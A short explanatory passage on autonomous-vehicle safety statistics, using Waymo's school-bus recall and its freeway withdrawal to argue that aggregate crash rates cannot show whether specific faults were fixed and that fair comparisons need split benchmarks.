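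The total number of crashes is also too coarse a measure to show whether a particular repair worked. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 serious-injury crashes over some distance and the automated cars have six. If a fault around school buses caused one more crash, the reduction would change from 94% to 93%, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Yet a car that repeatedly drives past children getting off a bus needs repair, even if its overall crash rate is low.

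The failures do not invalidate the average safety record either. Waymo knew of no collisions caused by the behaviour that led to its school-bus recall, and human drivers break the same law. Five of the six vehicles that passed the Austin bus on 12 January had human drivers. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses, but the public report does not give the rates. Those rates would help show how much risk the cars add, but all the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so one uncorrected error can recur in every city where they drive.

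Waymo's withdrawal from freeways may raise the fleet's overall crash rate in the next set of figures even if its city driving stays equally safe, because freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. A fair comparison with earlier years will need separate rates for city streets and a human benchmark that also excludes freeways.
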